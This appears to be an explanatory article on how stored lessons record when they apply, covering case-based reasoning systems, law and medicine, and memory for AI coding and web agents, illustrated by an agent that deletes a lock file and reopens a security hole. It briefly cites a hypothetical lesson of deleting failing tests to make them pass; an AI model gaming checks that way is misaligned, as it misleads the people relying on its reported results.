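# Recording When a Learned Lesson Applies: Case-Based Reasoning, Law, Medicine and AI Agent Memory

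## What a stored lesson contains and why its conditions get lost

A lesson is advice that a person, organisation or computer program draws from past experience and stores for later use. Most lessons hold only in some situations, and the set of situations in which a lesson holds is its scope. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves new problems by reusing solutions to old ones, has dealt with the problem of recording scope since the 1980s. Lawyers and doctors have dealt with it for much longer. AI agents now face this problem too, because they keep notes on their work and act on them in later tasks.

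Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, upgrades one library in a JavaScript project, and the tests start to fail. The project has a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in the project. According to the *package-lock.json* manual page for npm, JavaScript's standard package manager, the file exists so that every later install produces an identical set of packages. The lock file still holds old entries that clash with the upgraded library. The agent deletes the file and reinstalls everything, and the tests pass. It then saves the lesson "when tests fail after a dependency upgrade, delete the lock file and reinstall."

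A month later the agent upgrades a library in a second project, the tests fail, and it follows its lesson. In this project, the maintainers had used the lock file to keep another library at a release with a security fix, because the next release accidentally undid the fix. The reinstall fetches that next release, which reopens the security hole even though the tests pass.

Teams have reasons to pin packages like this. In March 2026 two releases of Axios, a widely used npm package, brought in a malicious dependency that downloaded a remote access trojan. *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urged organisations to pin their packages to known safe releases. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from the Austrian computer emergency response team CERT.at, describes a related case in Python. The developer of a package named umap removed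 it, and someone else took over the name and uploaded a different file under the same version number. Lock files kept existing projects on the original file until somebody regenerated them. But CERT.at also found that lock files from one Python tool, uv, can go on installing a malicious package after the public index has dropped it, so whether it is wise to keep a lock file depends on what is in it.

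### The parts of a lesson

The agent's one-sentence lesson has room for five parts, and the agent filled in two of them.

| Part | What the agent saved | What a fuller entry would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tests fail after a dependency upgrade | The same |
| Applicability conditions | Nothing | The lock file holds old entries that clash with the upgraded library |
| Advice | Delete the lock file and reinstall | The same |
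| Exceptions | Nothing | Someone is using the lock file to hold a package at a safe release |
| Source episode and outcome | Nothing | The project, the library, the error text, what the agent tried, and that the tests then passed |

A trigger is an event that brings a lesson up for consideration. An applicability condition is something that must be true of the present situation for the advice to be sound. People easily confuse the two because "when" can introduce either. "When tests fail after a dependency upgrade" is only a trigger, though it reads like a condition. Failing tests are a reason to consider deleting the lock file, but they don't show that deleting it is safe, because tests also fail in the project where deleting it does harm.

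An exception is a situation in which one should not follow the lesson even though its other conditions hold. Logically, one could write any exception as another condition ("and nobody is using the lock file to hold a safe release"). But a separate slot is practical because people tend to learn of exceptions later, after something has gone wrong, and adding a line is easier than reworking the entry.

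Organisations have used formats much like this. *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (Aha, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes a planning tool built by a group led by the US Naval Research Laboratory. The tool stores each lesson as a target task, a set of applicability conditions, a suggestion and the event the lesson came from. Each condition is a question with an answer. One lesson, drawn from a Navy collection, is for taking a standard medical inventory. Its questions are whether the inventory is of standard size (or a third below it) and whether the climate is tropical. If both answers are yes, the suggestion is to add a third to the inventory.

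This entry is far better than the coding agent's, but it still shows why an entry should record the event that led to the lesson. The paper's printed example omits that event, so a reader can't tell whether heat spoiled the supplies or tropical disease used them up, and the two explanations lead to different advice for a hot, dry desert.

### Why the episode does not settle the conditions

The coding agent could not have worked out the right conditions from its first success alone. Suppose it had logged ten features of the first project, such as the operating system, the version of npm and the number of packages. The advice might depend on any combination of these features, and every combination fits the one success equally well, which leaves 2^10, or 1,024, candidate sets of conditions. A second success in a project that shares only seven of the features would cut the number to 128, but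 one in a near-identical project would barely reduce it.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent logged the right features. The important feature of the first project was that nobody relied on the lock file for security, and logs rarely record that something was absent.

In practice, reasoners rely mostly on background knowledge to tell which features of a case matter. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, the standard overview of the field, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of one he treated two weeks earlier. He reuses the old diagnosis, assuming that important symptoms, rather than hair colour, prompted the memory. He can assume this because he already knows a good deal about disease. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, treats judging relevance as a separate step, "situation assessment", in which the reasoner determines which features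 of the present situation are relevant before looking for old cases. He warns that the explanations people use to judge relevance may be imperfect.

Advice that fixes one cause of an error may not fix another cause that produces the same message. DeployHQ's *Cannot find module @rollup/rollup-linux-x64-gnu (GLIBC version error)* (2026) describes an error message from Rollup, a tool that bundles JavaScript code. The message reports a missing module, attributes it to an npm bug, and recommends deleting the lock file and installed packages, then reinstalling. This works when the npm bug is the cause. But the same message also appears when the module installed correctly and the machine's system C library is too old to run it, in which case reinstalling doesn't help. The line that distinguishes the two causes is further down in the error output. An agent that saved only the top of the message and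 the fix would lose the condition under which the fix works.

### Three errors

A stored lesson can fail its user in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The advice itself may be wrong. If the coding agent had saved "when tests fail after an upgrade, delete the failing tests", the advice would have been bad for the first project as well as the second. This is a rule defect, and the remedy is to rewrite or discard the advice.

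The advice may also be sound, but the agent may apply it outside its scope. This is misapplication, and it happened in the second project. Misapplication does not depend on the outcome, so deleting the lock file would have been a misuse of the lesson even if the newer release had happened to be safe. The remedy is to record the missing condition or exception and leave the advice unchanged. An agent that mistakes misapplication for a rule defect will discard a lesson that was right in the first project. A single bad result is consistent with either problem, so telling them apart generally takes an experiment.

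The remaining error is failing to recall a sound lesson when it applies. Aha and colleagues call this the lesson distribution gap. They concluded from interviews at the Navy, NASA and elsewhere that intended users did not use lesson databases, partly because searching them was separate from their work and partly because the databases relied on people remembering to look at the right moment. Their tool instead monitors the planner's work and displays a lesson when the task and conditions match well enough.

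The researchers tested the tool on 100 simulated evacuation plans, using 11 lessons from the Navy's collection. With the lessons, the average operation took 32 hours 48 minutes instead of 39 hours 50 minutes, and casualties among evacuees fell from 11.5% to 8.7%. The test favored the tool, because the users were simulated, the researchers had built the plan evaluator with the available lessons in mind, and they compared the tool with having no lessons rather than with an ordinary search tool. The results are decent evidence that good lessons are worth recalling, but weak evidence about how often such a system would bring up the wrong one.

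If a system uses a lesson's conditions to decide when to show it, each condition added to prevent misapplication can also keep the lesson hidden when someone needs it.

### Where scope enters the case-based reasoning cycle

Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. A case is a stored record of a past problem, what someone did about it and how it turned out. It contains more than a lesson because it keeps the details instead of reducing them to advice, but the question of when to reuse it is the same.

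The system retrieves a case by describing the new problem and looking for the most similar old one. It can first check scope at this step. Aamodt and Plaza mention simple relevance tests, such as whether the old solution is the kind the new problem needs. Many systems compute only a similarity score and never check a stated condition.

At the reuse step, the system carries the old solution over to the new problem. It can check here whether any differences between the two situations matter. In simple classification tasks, it treats the differences as irrelevant and copies the answer. More elaborate systems adapt the old solution to fit. In the lock file example, comparing the two projects would reveal the security pin only if the agent had recorded what was in the first lock file.

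Revision means trying the solution and repairing it if it fails. Failures are the best source of information about scope. CHEF, a 1980s program that planned recipes, used causal knowledge to explain why a plan had failed. It then stored the general circumstances that would cause that failure, so that it could anticipate the problem next time. A system can only learn this way if it notices the failure. The tests passed in the second project, so the coding agent would have recorded another success, and the security hole might have gone unnoticed for months or forever. Aamodt and Plaza note a similar delay in medicine, where a treatment's result can take months to appear. They say that a system may store the case in the meantime but must mark it as not yet evaluated.

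In the last step, retain, the system decides what to keep and how to index it, which makes this the natural place to record conditions. In Kolodner's account in *Instructional Design*, the reasoner labels a case, when storing it, with the circumstances in which it should be recalled. She adds that the most discriminating labels come from a reasoner who has the background knowledge to analyse the case and makes the effort to do so. But the reasoner writes the label after one episode, when it knows least about which features mattered. Kolodner accepts that first explanations may be incomplete or wrong, and says that people refine them as later situations resemble or differ from the first. Refining a label requires returning to it, so a system that never revisits its entries keeps its first guess.

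### How a lesson reaches an agent's prompt

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading the current state of a task, choosing an action such as running a command, then reading the result and choosing again. By itself the model retains nothing from one task to the next. An agent with persistent memory writes to a store outside the model, often text files or a database, during or after a task. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, writes the reading step as m = Retrieve(M, o), where M is the whole store, o is the current observation and m is the few entries retrieved. The model then chooses its action based on its standing instructions, the observation and those entries. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Usually the software pastes the retrieved entries into the prompt as text, so the model reads the lock-file lesson as one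 more sentence. The lesson's conditions go unchecked unless the model checks them or someone has written code to do so.

*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) applies the four-step cycle to LLM agents. It defines a case as a problem, a solution, an outcome and metadata, which can include environmental conditions. A case can therefore record when its lesson applies. But the paper's retrieval formula compares the new problem only with the problem part of each old case, so conditions in the metadata don't affect which cases are retrieved. They can make a difference only if the model reads them afterwards and acts on them.

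Agents also lose conditions when they clean up their records. Luo and colleagues divide memory systems into those that keep raw logs of past tasks, those that turn each log into a critique or correction, and those that merge many similar logs into much shorter general rules. They consider it a benefit that critiques separate the valuable logic from the "specific noise" of the original run. But an agent has to decide what counts as noise when it has only seen the task it just finished, and in the first project the contents of the lock file would have looked like noise.

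Keeping everything may not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues report that unlimited growth of the store harms performance. They also report that agents tend to follow whatever worked before, so a small shift in context can lead them into error even when they have a corrected log to work from. The problem gets worse over time because, as they note, knowledge about a changing environment is usually conditional, and a search can still rate an outdated entry as highly relevant.

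In both law and medicine, a reader cannot simply look up which details of the original case or trial were essential. In Leake's example, a tax lawyer who wants a home-office deduction for a client has to show that the cases in which a court allowed the deduction are more relevant than the cases in which it did not. A clinical guideline panel has to judge whether a result from one group of patients holds for another.

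## Similarity used in place of stated conditions

Most case-based systems reuse the solution of the most similar old case without trying to work out which of its details were essential. Leake names two assumptions behind this. The first is that the world is regular, so similar problems have similar solutions. The second is that a reasoner tends to meet the same kinds of problem again, so its memory probably already holds a similar case.

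If both are true, a system can store cases with no applicability conditions at all. Each case's scope is then all the problems that are closer to it than to any other stored case. Nobody writes this scope down, and it shrinks whenever someone adds a new case nearby. Leake considers it an advantage to omit the conditions, because getting rules out of experts can be laborious and unreliable. Aamodt and Plaza trace a philosophical reason for omitting them to Wittgenstein, who observed that no useful list of necessary and sufficient features defines an everyday concept such as "chair" or "bird". One can still represent the concept by storing its instances.

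### Scoring by weighted sum

The usual measure of closeness is a weighted sum. For a new problem q and a stored case c, each described by n features, it is

S(q, c) = w₁·s₁(q, c) + w₂·s₂(q, c) + … + wₙ·sₙ(q, c)

where sᵢ is how alike the two are on feature i, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. The weights add up to 1. Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the case with the highest S.

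Suppose the coding agent from the lock-file example has two cases in memory. In the first project, it deleted the lock file and reinstalled. In the second, a maintainer had pinned a package for security, so the agent removed only the stale entries. Now the agent is working on a new project where the tests fail and a package is pinned for security. This time, somebody has recorded the pin as a feature. The numbers below are invented.

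| Feature | Weight | Likeness to first project | Likeness to pinned project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Upgraded library | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| npm version | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Security pin in lock file | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.86** | **0.50** |

The first project is easily the best match, so the agent deletes the lock file. The two projects differ on the one feature that determines whether the lesson applies, but their agreement on everything else outweighs that difference. If the entry had listed "no security pin" as a condition, that single mismatch would have ruled it out, however good the rest of the match.

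One could give the pin more weight. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the pinned project overtakes the first once the pin's weight passes about 0.34. The pin must have more than half of the total weight to guarantee that a case that differs on the pin never ranks above one that matches. But the same weights apply to every query, so when a build later fails because the disk is full, the agent might pass over its one case about full disks in favour of an unrelated case with the same pin status.

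A ranking also always puts some case first, even if none applies. If the agent had stored only the first project, it would have retrieved that case whatever the weights. A minimum score helps exclude plainly irrelevant cases, but a case that scores 0.86 will pass almost any threshold.

### Difference links in PROTOS

One remedy is to keep using similarity but also record the differences between neighbouring cases. PROTOS, a 1980s program that learned from an expert audiologist how to diagnose hearing disorders, did this. Bareiss, Porter and Murray (1989) trace one patient's case through the program in *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases*.

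PROTOS first used associations learned from earlier explanations to link the patient's features to possible diagnoses. The strongest candidate was a normal ear, so PROTOS compared the patient with its most typical stored example, or exemplar, of a normal ear. The patient had all eight of the exemplar's features, and PROTOS rated the match as strong. But the patient also had a notch in hearing at 4 kHz, a mild sensorineural loss and a history of noise exposure. The audiologist rejected the diagnosis, said that these three features were incompatible with a normal ear, and gave the correct diagnosis of noise damage to the cochlea.

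PROTOS then stored the patient as its first exemplar of noise damage and added a difference link from it to the normal-ear exemplar, labelled with the three features. When a later patient matches one exemplar imperfectly, PROTOS can follow such links to a better one. The link serves as an exception, marking circumstances in which resemblance to a normal ear should not lead to that diagnosis, and it is stored where the mistake is likely to happen again.

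The audiologist also taught PROTOS that some features are interchangeable only for certain diagnoses. For example, mild and moderate sensorineural loss can count as the same when the diagnosis being considered is noise damage. A fixed set of weights can't express this, because a feature's weight is the same for every diagnosis.

After 200 training cases, PROTOS classified all 26 test cases correctly. A perfect score on 26 cases is compatible with an error rate of about one in ten, and the test did not measure how much the difference links contributed. Bareiss (1991), in *A Reply to Reich's Book Review of Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition*, adds that the most common diagnosis in training never appeared in the test.

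A bigger limitation is that PROTOS created a difference link only after an expert told it that it was wrong. The coding agent had no expert to correct it, and its passing tests gave no sign of a mistake.

### Ranking cases by how easily they adapt

Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, retrieve the case that is easiest to adapt to the new problem rather than the most similar one, which may be hard or even impossible to adapt. Their system, Déjà Vu, designs control software for vehicles that carry coils of steel around a mill. It uses two kinds of knowledge to adapt old programs. "Specialists" each make one kind of local change, such as turning one-speed movement into two-speed movement, and "strategies" repair the side effects of these changes.

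Retrieval has three stages:

1. Déjà Vu discards every case that shares no specialist with the new problem.
2. It matches features of the remaining cases to features of the problem, but only where a specialist can bridge the difference. If this leaves part of the problem uncovered, it drops the case. It scores the others on how much local change they need.
3. It checks which strategies each surviving case would require, adds a penalty for them, and returns the case that needs the least work overall.

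In one example, a vehicle must carry a coil at two speeds, and the only stored case is for an empty vehicle moving at one speed. Specialists exist for both differences, but a faster vehicle uses more power and could run out, and a loaded one has to adjust its platform height to the coil's diameter. Déjà Vu detects both complications during retrieval, finds a strategy for each, and accepts the case. Without a specialist for speed, it would have needed a case that already matched on speed.

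This comes much closer to checking conditions than a weighted sum does. A difference that the system can't handle rules the case out, however well the rest of the case matches. In the lock-file example, a specialist for security pins could change "delete the lock file" to "delete everything except the pinned entry". Without that specialist, the system would discard the case.

Smyth and Keane compared similarity-based retrieval with adaptation-guided retrieval on 45 problems. When all 45 stored cases came from one mill layout, similarity found the most adaptable case 70% of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, the rate was only 12%, because cases from the same layout ranked higher even when a case from another layout was easier to adapt. Adaptation-guided retrieval scored 100% both times, but this means little because it searches for adaptability using the same knowledge that defines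 it. The fall from 70% to 12% shows that similarity can look adequate in a narrow memory and then fail badly when the memory becomes more varied. In a separate test with 100 cases, the version of Déjà Vu that used adaptation-guided retrieval solved the 45 problems in 120 seconds instead of 280.

However, someone has to write the specialists and strategies. Déjà Vu needed ten strategies for its steel mill. A general-purpose coding agent would need far more, and it would only detect differences that appear in its description of the problem.

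### Learning from outcomes which case to pick

PROTOS and Déjà Vu both need people to specify which differences matter. An agent could instead learn this from its results. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that researches questions on the web and keeps a bank of past tasks, each with the plan it used and whether the plan worked. The simpler version of the agent retrieves cases by similarity, on the stated assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. The other version learns which cases to pick.

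They describe both as a memory-based decision process. At each time t:

1. The agent is in a state sₜ (here, the task and what it has found so far) and has a case bank Mₜ. Each case is a triple (s, a, r) of a past state, the action taken and the reward.
2. It retrieves a case c with probability μ(c | sₜ, Mₜ), where μ is the retrieval policy.
3. The language model reads the state and the case, and chooses an action a with probability p(a | sₜ, c).
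4. The environment returns a reward rₜ.
5. The agent adds the triple (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ) to the case bank, which gives Mₜ₊₁.
6. The environment moves to the next state, and the loop starts again.

The probability that the agent takes action a is the sum of μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c) over all cases c in the bank. The language model, p, stays fixed, so only μ, which chooses the case, can improve. Zhou and colleagues show that the best μ chooses each case with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, M, c) / α). Q is the expected long-run reward from choosing that case, and a larger α spreads the choices more evenly across cases.

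The working system is simpler, treating each plan as a single step with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A small neural network learns from past attempts to predict the probability of success for each pairing of a task and a case, and the agent retrieves the cases with the highest predicted probabilities.

Learned selection in principle removes the need for a similarity assumption, because two tasks can look alike and still get different predictions for the same case. But the gain was small. After five rounds on a collection of question-answering datasets, the agent scored 85.44 with learned selection, 84.85 with similarity and 84.47 with no cases. Other experiments in the paper show a larger benefit from having cases, including 4.7 to 9.6 points on datasets that the agent had not collected cases from. The cases were useful, but there is little evidence here that learning to choose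 them is much better than taking the most similar ones. Questions that are answered by searching the web may also be an easy test, since a plan for one question rarely does harm when applied to another.

Retrieving more cases didn't help much either. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with four, and slightly worse ones with 32.

Learned selection can only be as good as its reward. If passing tests counts as success, the network will learn that the lock-file case works well in projects with a security pin. It can also credit a case for a task that the model would have solved without it. Whatever the network learns about a case's scope is stored in its weights, where nobody can read or correct it.

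### Opposite goals in embedding search

Most agents today search their memory with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and the agent retrieves the entries whose lists are closest to that of its current task. Because there are no named features to weigh, it is hard to see why an entry came up and hard to tell opposites apart. "Heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" get similar lists because they are about nearly the same things.

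Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *STRATA* that Hermes, an open-source agent with its own persistent memory, failed on a group of tasks about finding living things in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. Hermes scored -100 with one language model and -80 with another, while an agent with no memory solved the tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, Hermes retrieved a step-by-step procedure for a goal that looked similar but was actually the opposite, and following it exactly led to a state that the simulation penalises.

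This is negative transfer, meaning worse performance with a stored lesson than without it. But opposite goals don't explain all of Hermes's poor results. On AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps such as email, Hermes completed 30% of one set of tasks with the smaller model, while the agent without memory completed 63%. Few of those tasks seem to involve opposite goals that could be confused.

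STRATA, Zhu and colleagues' proposed memory system, begins by improving the similarity score. It gives a weight of 0.40 to the embedding of what an entry does, 0.25 to the embedding of its goal and applicability, 0.05 to shared words, and 0.30 to shared tags that name the app, the operation and the object. Removing the tags lowered the average score across benchmarks by 13.1 points.

They still can't prevent every confusion, because the score remains a weighted sum. Suppose the heating task has the tags "heat" and "tin", and the cooling entry has "cool" and "tin". The two share one of three distinct tags, so the tag term contributes 0.10 instead of 0.30. If everything else matched perfectly, the entry would score 0.80, well above STRATA's minimum of 0.35.

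So STRATA also uses contrast edges, each of which links two entries whose operations are opposites. When the agent retrieves one entry, it also gets the other, with a prominent warning not to confuse them. The entries can involve different objects, since a procedure for melting lead can mislead an agent that has to freeze tin. Zhu and colleagues tested STRATA without the edges, with edges they placed by hand, and with edges placed by a rule.

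| Benchmark | No contrast edges | Placed by hand | Placed by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 78.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 89.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The memoryless agent scored 80.6 on ScienceWorld with the same model, so the memory did not help there without contrast edges. The edges helped most on the two benchmarks with many opposite operations, as expected if they work for the reason given. But ScienceWorld had only 23 tasks, and scores varied a good deal between runs. The mechanism also depends on whether the model acts on the warning, and Zhu and colleagues tested only one family of models.

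The rule takes its opposites from a fixed list of two pairs: heat and cool, and create and delete. PROTOS's difference links were more expressive because they recorded whichever features separated two cases, though an expert had to approve them. Contrast edges need no expert and no prior mistake, but they would not have helped the coding agent, because both of its projects called for the same operation on the same kind of file. The relevant difference was a fact about one project's lock file.

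Another approach is to change what counts as similar. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past runs by workflow instead of wording. For each new run, a language model looks at the groups that the run's nearest neighbours belong to, and either adds the run to one of them or starts a new group. The model then writes a general skill for each group. On a new task, the agent retrieves similar runs from the same environment and their groups' skills.

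Qiu and colleagues tested this with three language models on tasks from ten environments. LifeMem had the best average with each model, beating the next-best memory by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Learning later tasks also improved its performance on earlier ones by 3% to 7% on average, whereas an agent that only retrieved similar runs got slightly or moderately worse on earlier tasks. This suggests that grouping by workflow reduces how much new cases interfere with old ones.

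LifeMem's approach doesn't prevent misapplication, though. With one of the models, the agent without memory scored 48 on web browsing, while every memory system, including LifeMem, scored about 33 or 34. Grouping by workflow might well also put opposite tasks together, since heating an object and cooling it can involve almost the same steps.

### Where similarity is good enough

The best argument for similarity is that it works without a theory of the domain. Leake points out that when people don't understand a domain well, their rules will be imperfect. Cases may give better answers because they record what really happened. Experts who resist writing rules are often happy to tell stories about past cases. In *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, Porter, Bareiss and Holte (1990) make a similar argument for exemplars, but admit that one must still work out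 how to judge similarity and how to index the exemplars.

Matching by similarity also tends to fail gradually. A rule whose conditions aren't met gives no answer, but a nearest neighbour gives a guess that gets worse as the neighbour gets further away. For many purposes, such a guess is much better than no answer. An estate agent who prices a 90-square-metre flat from the sale of an 85-square-metre one nearby will be off by a little, and by more if the only recent sale was of a 60-square-metre flat.

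Ordinary similarity search does help agents on average. In Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, an agent that searched a plain list of past episodes by embedding beat the memoryless agent on all four benchmarks with both models. Agents that stopped retrieving similar experience because of Hermes's results would lose this benefit.

The argument holds best where the right answer changes smoothly with the problem, as a price does with floor area. It fails where a single feature can reverse the answer. A project that matches an old one on 99 features out of 100 may still need cooling where the old one needed heating, and no compromise between the two would work. Adding cases makes the nearest neighbour nearer, but only on the features that the system records. Average scores are a poor guide to this risk because a memory can help a little on most tasks and do serious harm on a few.

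The claim that similarity needs no theory is also only partly true. Leake says that similar problems will have similar solutions given "the right way of describing" them, and somebody has to find that description. Smyth and Keane say that one could tune the weights in a similarity score until it favoured adaptable cases, but that this would add implicitly the adaptation knowledge that their method states explicitly.

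PROTOS mostly avoided this problem because audiologists give patients a standard set of tests, so the features that decide a diagnosis are usually in the file. Bareiss expected the program to do worse in domains without audiology's advantages. Software projects have no such standard file, so nothing ensures that a security pin gets recorded.

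## Preconditions derived from why a lesson worked

Similarity search does not show which features of an old case mattered. A reasoner that understands its domain can identify them by explaining why the old solution succeeded and keeping only the facts on which the explanation depends. Those facts become the lesson's applicability conditions. In principle, one success is enough to find them. The first lock-file project had ten logged features, which gave 1,024 candidate sets of conditions, and an explanation of why the fix worked would narrow these to one set.

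### Triangle tables in STRIPS

STRIPS, a planner from the Stanford Research Institute, chose actions for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Its description of each action had three parts: the facts that must be true beforehand (the precondition), the facts the action makes true, and the facts it makes false. For example, the robot can push a box through a door only if it is in the same room as the box and the door connects that room to the next one.

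Suppose a robot in room 1 has to fetch a box from room 2, next door. STRIPS finds a two-step plan: go through the door, then push the box back through it. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a way to store such plans in a triangle table. Each row lists the facts that hold just before a step and marks the ones that the step needs. The columns show where those facts come from. The first holds facts from the initial situation, and each of the others holds facts that one of the actions added.

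For each step, the table gives a set of facts sufficient to run the plan from that step to the end. These are the facts that the remaining steps need but do not produce. Fikes and colleagues call each set a kernel.

| Kernel | What must be true | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the door joins the two rooms | Go through the door, push the box back |
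| 2 | The robot and the box are in room 2, and the door joins the two rooms | Push the box back |
| 3 | The box is in room 1 | None |

PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans, checked the kernels from last to first. When it found a true one, it ran the next action and checked again. If somebody had already moved the box to room 1, the robot did nothing. If a push failed and left the box where it was, kernel 2 was still true, so the robot pushed again. If no kernel was true, STRIPS made a new plan. A lesson with several steps therefore has a separate scope for each point where an agent might start using it.

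STRIPS also worked out which details of a plan it could change. It couldn't replace every name with a variable. If the second step used a special push that only works from room 2 into room 1, the plan would have to keep room 2. But the robot just happens to start in the room where the box ends up. The same plan would work if the robot started in one room and pushed the box from a second room into a third.

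To tell these apart, STRIPS gave each occurrence of a name its own variable and then re-proved each step's precondition. It set variables equal, or gave one a fixed value, only where a proof required it. In the box plan, the robot has to enter the room that contains the box, and doors have to connect the rooms, but nothing else about the original rooms matters.

The procedure can also derive an exception. A plan to push one box to one place and a second box to another generalises to any boxes, so it could be applied to the same box twice, and the second push would then undo the first. STRIPS therefore recorded that the first box stays in place only if the two boxes are different.

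General plans helped when something went wrong. In one run, the robot was heading through a second room into a third and found a box blocking the door between them. Fikes and colleagues report that PLANEX found other values for the plan's variables and sent the robot around through a fourth room.

They also ran five planning problems with and without stored plans. Stored plans cut the time for the fourth problem from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, but cut the time for the third only from 7 minutes 3 seconds to 6 minutes 34 seconds. STRIPS could solve the fifth only with stored plans. They had designed the sequence to demonstrate the different uses of stored plans, so these figures don't indicate how often a stored plan would help in ordinary use.

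### Explanation-based generalization

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, turned this idea into a method for any domain. The learner needs four inputs, which they illustrate with the problem of learning when it is safe to stack one object on another:

- **A goal concept.** It is safe to stack x on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- **An example.** A red box sits safely on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1. The description also covers other details, such as who owns each object.
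- **A domain theory.** Weight is volume times density, an object is lighter than another if its weight is less, and an end table weighs 5 unless one knows otherwise.
- **An operationality criterion.** The learner must state its conditions in terms that are easy to check, such as volume and density. Without this requirement, it could just return the goal concept and learn nothing.

The learner first proves that the example satisfies the goal. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the end table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe.

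It then drops every fact that the proof did not use, including the colours, the owners and the fact that the top object is a box. It keeps the volume and density of the top object and the fact that the bottom one is an end table.

Finally, it works backwards from the goal to find out how far the remaining values can vary. Stacking x on y is safe if x is lighter than y. That is true if x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂ and w₁ < w₂. By the domain theory, w₁ is the volume v of x times its density d, and w₂ is 5 if y is an end table. The learner substitutes these and gets its rule:

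It is safe to stack x on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5.

The condition v × d < 5 appears nowhere in the example. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a learner that only compares examples would normally try simpler features first, and would have to consider a vast number of irrelevant ones before this product.

The rule's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. It doesn't cover a sturdy desk, because the proof relied on weight and never used the alternative condition that y is not fragile. An agent with only this rule would miss many safe stacks. Failing to recall a lesson where it applies is usually less harmful than applying it where it doesn't.

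What the learner keeps depends heavily on its goal. Suppose the coding agent's goal is for the tests to pass, and it explains its first success with the lock file. The proof depends on the fact that old entries in the file clashed with the upgraded library, so the agent adds this condition to its original lesson. Security pins don't appear in the proof, because the tests pass with or without them. The agent would derive "nobody is using the lock file to hold a safe release" only if its goal also required that no package move to a release with a known security hole.

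### How CHEF explained a failed recipe

A reasoner can also explain failures. In a well-known example, a user asks CHEF, the recipe planner, for a stir-fry of beef and broccoli. CHEF takes its recipe for beef with green beans, swaps the vegetable and runs the result in a simulated kitchen, where the broccoli comes out soggy. CHEF then uses its causal rules to explain the failure. Frying meat gives off liquid, the broccoli was in the pan with the meat, and liquid makes crisp vegetables soggy. CHEF repairs the recipe by frying the beef and broccoli separately.

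CHEF then needs to work out when the failure would happen again. Hammond (1986), in *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures*, uses the causal explanation of a failure to derive the features that predict it. The rules that explain the soggy broccoli apply to meat and crisp vegetables in general, so CHEF stores a warning about stir-frying any meat with any crisp vegetable. When a user later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicts the problem before it starts to cook. It indexes successful plans by the problems they avoid as well as the goals they satisfy, so it can look for a recipe that already deals with the liquid (Hammond, 1986, *CHEF*).

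The warning is an exception to the lesson "fry everything together", and CHEF learned it at the right level of generality from a single failure. PROTOS needed an audiologist to name the features that separated two diagnoses, whereas CHEF derived the relevant features from its rules. But CHEF still needed the simulator to report that the broccoli was soggy, and the coding agent had no such report of failure in its second project.

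### How CASEY judged differences between patients

A system can keep the explanation of why a lesson worked and check it against each new situation, instead of writing out conditions in advance. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart disease described in *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning* (Koton, 1988), did this. Koton built it on top of a slow existing program that diagnosed patients from a causal model of the heart.

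In Koton's example, the new patient is Oprah, and the most similar patient in memory is Mary. The explanation of Mary's condition includes a thickened wall in her left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The evidence for the thickening was a "strain" pattern on her electrocardiogram, which Oprah's does not show. A weighted similarity score would count this difference only as a mismatch.

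CASEY checks whether the explanation still holds despite the difference. It searches the causal model for other evidence of a thickened left ventricle and finds that Oprah has two such signs, one on her electrocardiogram and one on her chest X-ray. It keeps that part of the explanation and substitutes the new evidence. Koton calls a difference like this repairable. The two women's temperatures also differ, by a tenth of a degree, but both are normal, so that difference is insignificant. If every difference is insignificant or repairable, CASEY reuses the old diagnosis with the repairs. Otherwise it rejects the match and runs the full causal model.

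CASEY has a model that can diagnose new patients, but it still consults old patients' cases because checking an old explanation takes much less work than building a new one. Koton (1988), in *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, reports that the technique gave the same solution as the model with about a hundredth of the effort on average.

The model also limits what CASEY can detect. It did not use a patient's age or sex as evidence, though Koton says that sex is causally related to heart disease. CASEY treats a difference as insignificant if it leaves the explanation intact, so a difference in sex could not invalidate a match. The model also could not represent two conditions jointly causing a third. Koton partly compensated by having CASEY generalise over all of a patient's features, including those with no role in the model, so that it could learn some of the missing associations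 from experience.

### Derivational analogy

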